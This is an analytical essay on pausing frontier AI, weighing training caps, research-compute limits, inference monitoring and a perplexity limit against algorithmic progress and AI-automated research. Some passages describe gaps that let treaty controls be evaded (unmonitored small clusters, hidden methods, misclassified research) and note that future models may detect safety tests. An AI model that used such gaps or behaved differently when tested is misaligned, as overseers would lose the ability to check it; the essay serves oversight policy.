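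A freeze on research compute would slow algorithmic progress more than a training cap alone, but its effect builds up gradually, so it helps less when the cap's margin is small. A margin of 10 would last 2.6 to 4.3 years under the freeze if hiring continued, compared with 2.1 years under a training cap alone.

The AI Futures simulation suggests that the date of a freeze also matters. With one forecaster's settings and no freeze, AI systems take over all of a laboratory's coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute both stop growing at the start of 2027, this happens in 2039, about nine years later than without a freeze. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, it happens in early 2031, a delay of about a year. The later freeze causes less delay because companies would already have most of the chips they needed and would keep them.

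An actual cut is the only one of these limits that would slow research from the first day. It is also the least sensitive to how fast ideas get harder to find, with a range of only 13 to 15 years in the table. It would be much harder politically than a freeze, since companies would have to stop using equipment they had already paid for or use it for other work.

If progress starts at 6x a year instead, every lifetime in the table is about two-fifths shorter. In the rows with growing staff, laboratories are assumed to more than double their workforce each year, which none could do for a decade. Progress would therefore probably be slower than those rows show, unless AI systems did a large part of the research.

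## What existing AI systems make possible during a pause

A training cap applies to new models, so the ones companies trained before the pause would stay in use. Under a low cap, they would also remain the most capable in the world for some time. With catch-up progress of 10x to 20x a year, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need two to three years to match Grok 4. Meanwhile, people could keep improving the older models and use them as researchers to find better algorithms sooner.

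### Improving models that already exist

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further, letting it reason for longer, or giving it better tools. To compare these improvements with a training cap, researchers convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the original training compute would have had to increase to produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Most of the improvements they surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5x, and some more than 20x, while further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. Companies have since built many of the same techniques into their products, so these figures for 2023 models are a poor guide to how much is left to gain.

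A tool's compute-equivalent gain is the increase in training compute that would improve a model's score by the same amount. For example, if a new tool raises a model's score on MMLU-Pro from 50% to 70%, the log-odds increase by 0.85. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute adds 0.79, so the tool is worth 10^(0.85/0.79), or about 12x. The gain depends on the test, because the same improvement would be worth only 3.4x on a test where scores rise twice as steeply with compute.

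The margin between a compute cap and the danger level does not protect against improvements to existing models. Training a model like Grok 4 again would take 500 times the MIRI cap, but Grok 4's weights already exist, so nobody would need to. The relevant margin is the distance between the best existing model and the danger level. If that distance is equivalent to 10x in training compute, improvements worth 10x would close it without anyone breaking the cap.

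Whether a cap covers post-training depends on its wording. The MIRI draft covers it and sets a strict limit of 10^23 FLOP for older models, which is 0.02% of the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 3% of that used for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further. The rounded compute totals for the two models differ by about 10^24 FLOP, so the limit would probably have ruled out R1 as DeepSeek built it. Better post-training methods would weaken this limit, just as better pre-training methods weaken the main cap. The rule also has to count all the further training a model receives, or a developer could exceed the limit by splitting the training into several runs that are each below it.

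A limit on pre-training alone would not restrict post-training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise this problem with Pachocki's plan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Such a system could probably build smarter ones despite the limit.

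OpenAI's perplexity figures offer some support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing little change in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which leaves post-training and reasoning to explain most of the improvement. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. By that paper's average estimate of the effect of compute, this equals the gain from about 500x as much training compute. But the three LLaMA families behind the average, taken separately, give estimates from about 130x to 40,000x, so the calculation shows only that the gain was large. Mowshowitz also notes that Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and compute, has doubts about the curve.

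The main disagreement is over whether post-training adds new abilities or only brings out those that pre-training has already created. Pachocki takes the second view in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He writes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. If he is right, a halt to pre-training would limit how much existing models could improve, though nobody knows where that limit is. However, one upgrade is weak evidence, because the newer model may well have had better post-training too.

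A training cap does not count longer reasoning, which happens at inference, though a cap like MIRI's does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Epoch AI's collection put the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10x on science and mathematics, and users can go further by paying for more attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a program can check the answer, ten independent attempts succeed 65% of the time and 44 attempts succeed 99%. Extra attempts help much less without a reliable check, because nobody knows which answer to keep, so inference compute is most valuable in fields like mathematics and programming. The cost also limits who can use it. Barnett points out that if reaching a dangerous level takes a great deal of inference compute, it may only be feasible on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

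A cap on training does not restrict tools and other software built around a model. These include search, programs that let a model edit and run code, written instructions for particular jobs, and systems that divide work among several copies of a model. Most of this is ordinary code or text, and a developer can test a new version by running the model on some tasks. Gains from tools are also the hardest to express as training compute, because they vary by task. A calculator makes a model nearly perfect at long multiplication, which might otherwise take an enormous training run, but does not improve its writing. Gains from tools will probably run out sooner than the others, because a tool only helps a model that can use it.

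Two earlier estimates give a very rough rate for these gains. Ho guesses that training efficiency, including post-training, improves 10x a year, while the estimate for text prediction alone is about 3x. Dividing the first by the second leaves about 3x a year for post-training and anything else that improves benchmark scores without improving text prediction. At that rate, existing models would gain the equivalent of 10x more training compute in about two years. A strict limit on further training should slow this, but it wouldn't limit gains from longer reasoning or better tools.

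### Ten times the research labour

Existing models can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. This adds research labour but not compute for experiments, so the benefit depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

The table shows how ten times the labour would affect a cap with a margin of 100, based on the earlier production function and starting from efficiency growth of 3x a year. The third column assumes the faster pace lasts as long as the cap. The last column is based on the earlier middle case, in which β and λ are both 0.5, and assumes that compute and labour stay constant after the tenfold jump while ideas get harder to find.

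| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort | Years on the cap if the faster pace lasts | Years on the cap if ideas get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra labour | 1x | 4.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 (weak substitution) | 1.8x | 2.3 | 12 |
| 0.71 (American manufacturing) | 2.4x | 1.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.2x | 1.3 | 9 |
| 2 (strong substitution) | 4.3x | 1.0 | 8 |

If the faster pace could last, a tenfold rise in labour would roughly halve the life of the cap under weak substitution and cut it to a quarter under strong substitution. With a real freeze on experiment compute, the pace probably couldn't last. The last column suggests that a single jump in labour would then shorten the cap's life by between a quarter and a half, and that the cap would still last longer than one that let experiment compute grow.

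The elasticity matters much more if labour grows a thousandfold. Under weak substitution, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers there are. In the range Forethought considers most likely, a thousand times the labour gives 10 to 32 times the effort. If that pace lasted, the cap would fail after seven weeks to five months. The economic estimates behind such figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a large extrapolation, as Forethought warns.

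Counting workers may also understate what better AI researchers could do. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. An economist's elasticity for extra workers does not capture the effect of better workers or of workers who think faster. Forethought adds that developers could choose whichever line of research needs the least compute, so a compute shortage would have to block every line to stop progress. But eight people's guesses about a hypothetical workforce are weak evidence, and a company whose best researchers are waiting for chips may not gain much from having more researchers like them.

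People worry more about a feedback loop than a single jump. Better algorithms could let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then find better algorithms still faster. Suppose the elasticity is 1 and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Research effort then grows with the square root of efficiency, and progress accelerates only if β is less than half of λ. If the compute needed per experiment also falls by the same factor, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and β only has to be less than λ. The rough figures in the previous section put β about equal to λ, which is the boundary in this second case, so a small error in either direction would change whether we should expect progress to speed up or die away.

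Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite any shortage of compute, AI research could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no additional hardware. A low training cap should make this less likely during a pause. Some discoveries help only when a developer trains a new model, and until a model trained under the cap can beat the old ones, the AI systems doing the research can improve only through post-training, better tools and more efficient inference. A cap set at the size of today's largest training run would not impose this delay, because developers could immediately use every improvement in training methods to train a better AI researcher.

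### How much research AI systems did in 2026

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This share also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If the 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, the company would finish the same work only 1.35 times as fast. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, if the tasks it leads are the less important ones.

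OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

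Less well-defined research seems to be harder for AI systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. This fits the general picture that AI systems carry out research better than they choose or judge it, although two papers is a tiny sample and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

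None of this measures how much faster AI progress has become. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and examined scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

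The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other sources of error, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI. So far AI has contributed mostly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

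The estimate is fragile, and outsiders cannot check much of it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4x when the data include other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thinks the report is "missing too much".

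Other evidence is mixed. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's, going from at least 1.5x in one model's documentation to about 1.7x in another's, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The second figure left out the newest unreleased models. At OpenAI, pre-training also sped up sharply in 2026, but Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He does say that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models and could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

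### What the acceleration would do to a cap

If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, a rise to 1.9x means AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7x. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same number in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

The change is even bigger for a training cap. If compute grows 5x a year and methods improve efficiency 3x a year, methods account for 41% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If that total growth rises by 70% and compute contributes no more than before, the whole increase comes from methods. With the old total set at 100, their contribution rises from 41 to 111, or 2.7 times as much. The efficiency rate then goes from 3x a year to 3^2.7, or about 20x.

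The table repeats this calculation for METR's low, central and high figures, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI in each case. The calculations assume that progress on the index follows effective compute.

| Overall pace at Anthropic | Part due to AI | Rate, if it was 3x | Life of a margin of 100 | Rate, if it was 6x | Life of a margin of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | none | 3x | 4.2 years | 6x | 2.6 years |
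| 1.3x | 1.24x | 6x | 2.6 years | 14x | 1.8 years |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 20x | 1.5 years | 65x | 1.1 years |
| 3x | 2.6x | 230x | 0.8 years | 1,400x | 0.6 years |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and even the central one is probably too pessimistic for a pause. Some of the measured gain may come from post-training on easily checked tasks, which would not reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model from scratch nearly as much. Anthropic's researchers also had a growing supply of compute. A limit on experiments would take that away, but a training cap alone would not, and it would leave researchers with the same AI assistants. The 3x to 10x range for frontier progress came mostly from models released before October 2025. METR's result, like the LLaMA 3.1 data, is a reason for a cautious government to plan for 20x.

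Forecasters reacted strongly to the report. In August even the most aggressive of the forecasts by Lifland and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven pace of 1.7x or more by November. They now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Several methods went into this:

- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027.
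- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of their simulation that match a 1.7x pace gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a pace of 1.2x in May.

Most of these methods draw on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters also published quickly and say that their modelling may contain errors, though they think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a great deal. For a pause, whether the system arrives in 2027 or 2029 matters less than whether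 governments act before or after it arrives.

### Why inference would need monitoring

The plan that Barnett analyses restricts training but lets people run existing models freely. That makes sense while those models are harmless and people do most of the research. Once a model can replace researchers, people can do research by running it, so a pause that monitors only training would miss most of the work that undermines it. Rules about which experiments human researchers may run would also become much less effective.

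Inference is much harder to monitor than training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, while a single cluster of only a few can run it. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so these models would just fit on an unmonitored cluster.

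One such cluster would make little progress, because it could run only a limited number of AI researchers, and they would have to share the chips with their own experiments. The greater danger is in large data centres, where a company could assign thousands of chips to AI researchers and truthfully report that it was only running a model. A rule that requires companies to use all their compute for inference, the stopgap suggested in *How to pace the US frontier*, would allow this. The more durable version of that proposal avoids the problem by reserving most compute for outside users, although some of them might also be doing AI research.

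Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference. Inspectors could look for prohibited work, such as AI research, or they could verify that chips run only approved models that are not dangerous. The first would let people keep using the best models, but much AI research looks like ordinary programming, so inspectors would have to read a lot of private work or accept many mistakes. The second is simpler to define, but it would take the most capable models away from everyone who had come to depend on them. In either case, governments would have to find and monitor every cluster large enough to run a dangerous model, even small ones.

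Ordering companies to delete the model would not solve the problem either. Training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and a company could have made another copy before inspectors came. Nobody has a way to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If the weights have leaked or the developer has published them, Barnett thinks stopping people from running the model could become effectively impossible.

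All of this favours starting a pause before research is automated, but governments may not know when that is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. A government that relied on published documents would therefore have been months behind.

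Preparing for inference monitoring from the start of a pause would therefore be safer than waiting for proof that research has been automated. According to Barnett, the mechanisms for telling training apart from inference, and for checking what chips are running, still have to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. They would also have to withstand attacks by the governments whose data centres they monitor.

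## Limits that change as algorithms improve

A fixed training cap weakens over time because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Without banning any research, governments could lower the cap as methods improve, limit the compute that companies spend on looking for better methods, or replace the FLOP limit with a limit on some property of the finished model.

### Lowering the cap each year

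The simplest rule divides the cap by the efficiency rate every year:

cap after t years = C / g^t

If the cap fell as fast as algorithms improved, the compute needed to reach the danger level would remain the same multiple of the cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would drop to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. The best model that a developer could legally train from scratch would stay about as capable as on the first day of the pause.

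The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't include a schedule like this, but it allows the thresholds to change. The head of the coalition's technical body could change them immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A yearly reduction written into the treaty would probably be more reliable, since a government that disliked it would need the other's agreement to stop it, whereas under the draft either government could keep the cap high by withholding approval.

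The rule requires an estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, though even a poor estimate helps. Suppose the margin is 500 and governments lower the cap by 3x a year, but methods improve by 6x a year. The margin then halves every year and lasts nine years, compared with 3.5 years under a fixed cap. If methods improve by 10x a year, the margin lasts 5.2 years instead of 2.7.

Inspectors would have better data on the rate of algorithmic progress than outside researchers such as Whitfill and colleagues, who estimated it at about 3.5x a year from public models alone. Scher and colleagues expect the MIRI draft's disclosure rules for training runs, along with tests of the resulting models, to keep the technical body at least somewhat up to date on this progress.

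But inspectors would learn only about methods that developers use in declared runs. If a company discovered a better method and saved it for later, the records of those runs wouldn't show it. Companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, and a falling cap would give them another reason, because every improvement they revealed would be evidence for lowering the cap further. Regulators could allow for this by lowering the cap faster than the measured rate of algorithmic progress. At 6x a year, the MIRI cap would drop to 10^22 FLOP in 2.6 years, and would by then rule out many harmless, useful models. The draft's exceptions for things like medical technology would have to cover many more models.

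### Why a falling cap has a floor

A treaty can set the cap at any number, but inspectors can only enforce it on chips they know about. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. Scher and colleagues chose that size partly to fit the training thresholds. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format. At half that speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second:

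10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

The unmonitored chips could reach the draft's reporting threshold in a week, but a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, or two years, which makes it impractical.

After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, a one-week training run can produce what used to take two years. If efficiency triples every year, that gain takes 4.2 years. To keep such a run impractical, governments would have to shrink the unmonitored allowance as quickly as they lower the cap.

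| Years at 3x a year | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap | Cluster that would need two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 4.2 | 10^22 | 1 week | 0.16 of an H100 |

If methods improve 3x a year, the allowance falls below a single H100 after two and a half years. At 10x a year, that takes a little over a year. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to come down to 8 H100-equivalents, which would make up for only about seven and a half months of progress at 3x a year. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

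Clusters also get harder to find as they shrink. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find from its size and power use, and one with 10,000 probably is too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. There would also be many more small clusters to find, since a million H100s would fill 100 data centres of 10,000 chips each or 62,500 clusters of 16.

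Limiting smaller clusters would also require different evidence of compliance. A government can use satellites to look for another's largest data centres, but for small clusters it would depend much more on the other government's sales records, reporting laws and police, and so on that government's honesty. Earlier arms-control treaties ran into similar problems. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

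These problems matter only once a small run can produce a dangerous model, so setting the cap far below the danger level still delays them. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train when the pause begins and that methods improve by 3x a year. A fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit the dangerous run after 5.7 years. A falling cap would still prohibit it then, but 16 unmonitored H100s could complete it in two years. Seven years into the pause, they would need less than six months, and shortly before the ten-year mark they would need a week. A falling cap therefore restrains companies that obey the law for as long as it keeps falling, but adds only a few years of protection against anyone who doesn't.

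### Limiting the compute used for research

Evidence that experiments are a major input to algorithmic progress suggests that limiting research compute slows the discovery of better methods. The most detailed proposal for such a limit is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The paper proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that companies then move most of their compute away from making models more capable.

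In the paper's example of a company before any slowdown, 66% of compute goes to capabilities, including a small amount of customer use that feeds back into training. After the change, that share falls to 20%. Most of the difference goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of compute, and the rest goes to safety research and to classifiers that check for misuse.

The disclosure would work as follows:

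1. The company logs every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and what model, code or data it involved.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. A mixture of AI systems and people classifies each job by whether it contributes to capabilities.
4. The company publishes the totals along with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor verifies them.

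In the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a disclosure every two weeks. Each one would also describe perhaps 30 projects the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so outsiders could judge whether the classification was fair. The projects would be chosen at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. At first, companies could make these disclosures under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen would like to move them later to financial reports or another channel where a false statement carries real legal liability.

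"Capabilities" here covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, and any internal use of models that supports this work. AI systems doing AI research would count towards the limit, which closes a large gap in rules that only require companies to stop training. Safety research that also makes models more capable counts too.

The earlier version by Lifland and colleagues avoided classifying research by setting minimum shares for outside customers and published safety work. They would also have the government measure the capability of frontier models, partly with private tests that are harder to train for, and adjust the minimum shares based on the results. This would let the limit respond to better algorithms. If capability kept rising quickly despite the rule, the government would cut the research share further without having to work out which discovery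 was responsible.

IFP's more conditional version would apply only after a company crossed a risk threshold for automated AI research. Governments would then encourage the company to move resources towards wider use of AI or making automated research safer.

### What a 15% limit would achieve

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when AI systems doing AI research make progress very fast. The AI Futures Project's models treat experiment compute as the main constraint on research once AI systems do most of the coding, so cutting that compute has a large effect in these models.

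A simple calculation gives about the same answer. Suppose that capabilities compute falls from 66% of the total to 15%, a factor of 4.4, while the company's total compute keeps growing at 3.7x a year, the rate that Ho and Whitfill give for a leading laboratory. The amount spent on capabilities is back at its old level after

ln(4.4) / ln(3.7) = 1.1 years

From then on, the company follows roughly the path it would have followed anyway, about a year late. The delay is shorter if labour can partly replace compute, and longer if the company's total compute grows more slowly, perhaps because investors lose interest.

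The main weakness of limiting the share of compute used for research is that a company that doubles its number of chips can double its research and still comply. To hold research compute constant, the permitted share would have to fall as fast as the total grew, from 15% to about 4% after one year and 1.1% after two. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would be simpler, but a uniform limit would be harder on small companies, and one based on past use would favour the largest.

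Errors in the disclosures would also reduce the delay. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme is not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to misreport. With additional measures, they think the error could be limited to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company reporting 15% might be using 21%. By the same calculation, the delay would then fall from thirteen and a half months to about ten and a half, which is tolerable. They worry more about the definition of capabilities research than about the arithmetic, because many projects are borderline and a company can gradually start classifying them in its own favor without anyone deciding to lie.

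Larsen and Dean published their proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail. They also think that a year's delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable, such as the MIRI agreement or AI Futures' own international plan.

The proposal is most useful combined with a training cap, because it doesn't by itself stop a company from putting most of its permitted 15% into one very large training run. A training cap alone would let the company spend all its compute on experiments. Under both limits, the company could neither build a much larger model nor search for better methods at full speed. If research limits slowed efficiency gains from 3x a year to 1.7x, the 100-fold gain that lets a week's run replace a two-year run would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. A falling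 cap would therefore also stay enforceable for twice as long.

### How perplexity works

Perplexity is a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Language models work through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token they assign a probability to every possible continuation. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

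and perplexity is e raised to that number. Suppose that a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The average of −ln(p) is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its log-perplexity would be 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5.

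A limit on perplexity would forbid developers from training a model beyond a set score for predicting a standard text. It would account for better pre-training methods without anyone having to estimate how quickly they improve efficiency. If a new method let a developer reach the limit with a third of the compute, the developer would have to stop training at that point. The same would apply if the method were secret, if an AI system had discovered it, or if the improvement came from better data.

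Another advantage of perplexity over tests of particular abilities is that it generally falls gradually during pre-training, and developers can measure it as they go. They could therefore stop training at the limit, whereas they might learn only after training that a model had become good at breaking into computer systems.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Jakub Pachocki proposed such a limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026. If he is right that later training mostly brings out abilities that pre-training has already created, a measure of pre-training should be a good guide to what a model could become. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and Pachocki published its scores to encourage other developers to do the same.

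The scores come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table's third column converts each score into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
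|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 2.0 | 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki expects models in that range to have important new abilities, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects such models to be better at noticing when people are testing them, which would make safety tests less reliable.

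Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would have to reach a monitoring milestone before crossing an agreed limit. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He sets no date for a first limit. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* noted that neither his post nor the early coverage mentioned any other developer agreeing to the idea.

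Pachocki lists four difficulties, and they are not equally serious.

Log-perplexities from different laboratories are hard to compare because developers train on different data, test on different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, with a total −ln(p) of 200, but one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, so only one of them would violate a limit of 0.9. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested dividing by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens, which removes this difference. Comparison is also possible when companies cooperate. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens, and it scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

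**Distance from real tasks.** People don't generally choose a model for its perplexity, and the score can't be used to tell which abilities will appear at which level. Google DeepMind researchers have also pointed out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki replies that new abilities have come with lower perplexity in the past. This is true of OpenAI's models, but nearly everything about them improved over the same years, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from better prediction.

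**Gains after pre-training** are the most serious of the four problems, because the score doesn't measure what step-by-step reasoning adds. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly three years of progress.

Some text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have a log-perplexity above some floor greater than zero, and nobody knows where that floor is. As models approach it, the same improvement in the score will correspond to a larger gain in ability. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes two-fifths. A slightly looser limit could therefore permit a much more capable model.

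### The AI Futures critique

On 2 December, Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing AI development.

They are less worried than Pachocki about comparing laboratories, because they think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They think AI companies should slow down now, although the unknown floor and the distance from real tasks make it hard to decide when a limit should begin.

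They add that a bad score does not prove that a model is weak, a problem Pachocki doesn't discuss. A very capable model can still score terribly because of one narrow failure. Auditors would have to read the training code, examine the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerged. Some cases would be unclear even if everyone were honest. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model on something other than predicting the next token, and perplexity would then be a weaker measure of the model's abilities.

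This makes the limit less simple. A FLOP count can overstate how dangerous a model is, but it is at least a firm record of the computing that went into it. With a perplexity score, someone has to judge whether the test was fair, and Pachocki hasn't said who that would be.

Larsen and colleagues still favour adopting the limit as it stands. They think the most blatant manipulation would probably be discovered, and the standard could then be improved. They also think that missing the gains from post-training makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. That seems fair as long as companies and governments treat the limit as a start. It would be a mistake to relax other controls because perplexity had stopped falling, since post-training might by then account for most of the progress.

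### Comparing the limits

| | Falling training cap | Limit on research compute | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors need to know | FLOP in each run, and the efficiency rate | How each company uses its chips | The score of every base model on a fair test |
| Effect on better pre-training | Offsets it if the estimated rate is right | Slows its discovery | Offsets it automatically |
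| Effect on better post-training | Little, without a separate limit | Slows its discovery | None |
| Main weakness | Unmonitored chips eventually become sufficient | A share grows with the company's total compute | Existing base models can keep improving |

A perplexity limit works best if pre-training research suddenly accelerates. If AI systems raised efficiency gains to 20x a year and governments kept lowering a training cap by only 3x a year, a margin of 500 would be gone in 3.3 years. A perplexity limit would need no adjustment. But like a falling cap, it is hard to enforce on small clusters. Once a few unmonitored chips can train a model beyond the limit, inspectors may never see the model they are supposed to test.

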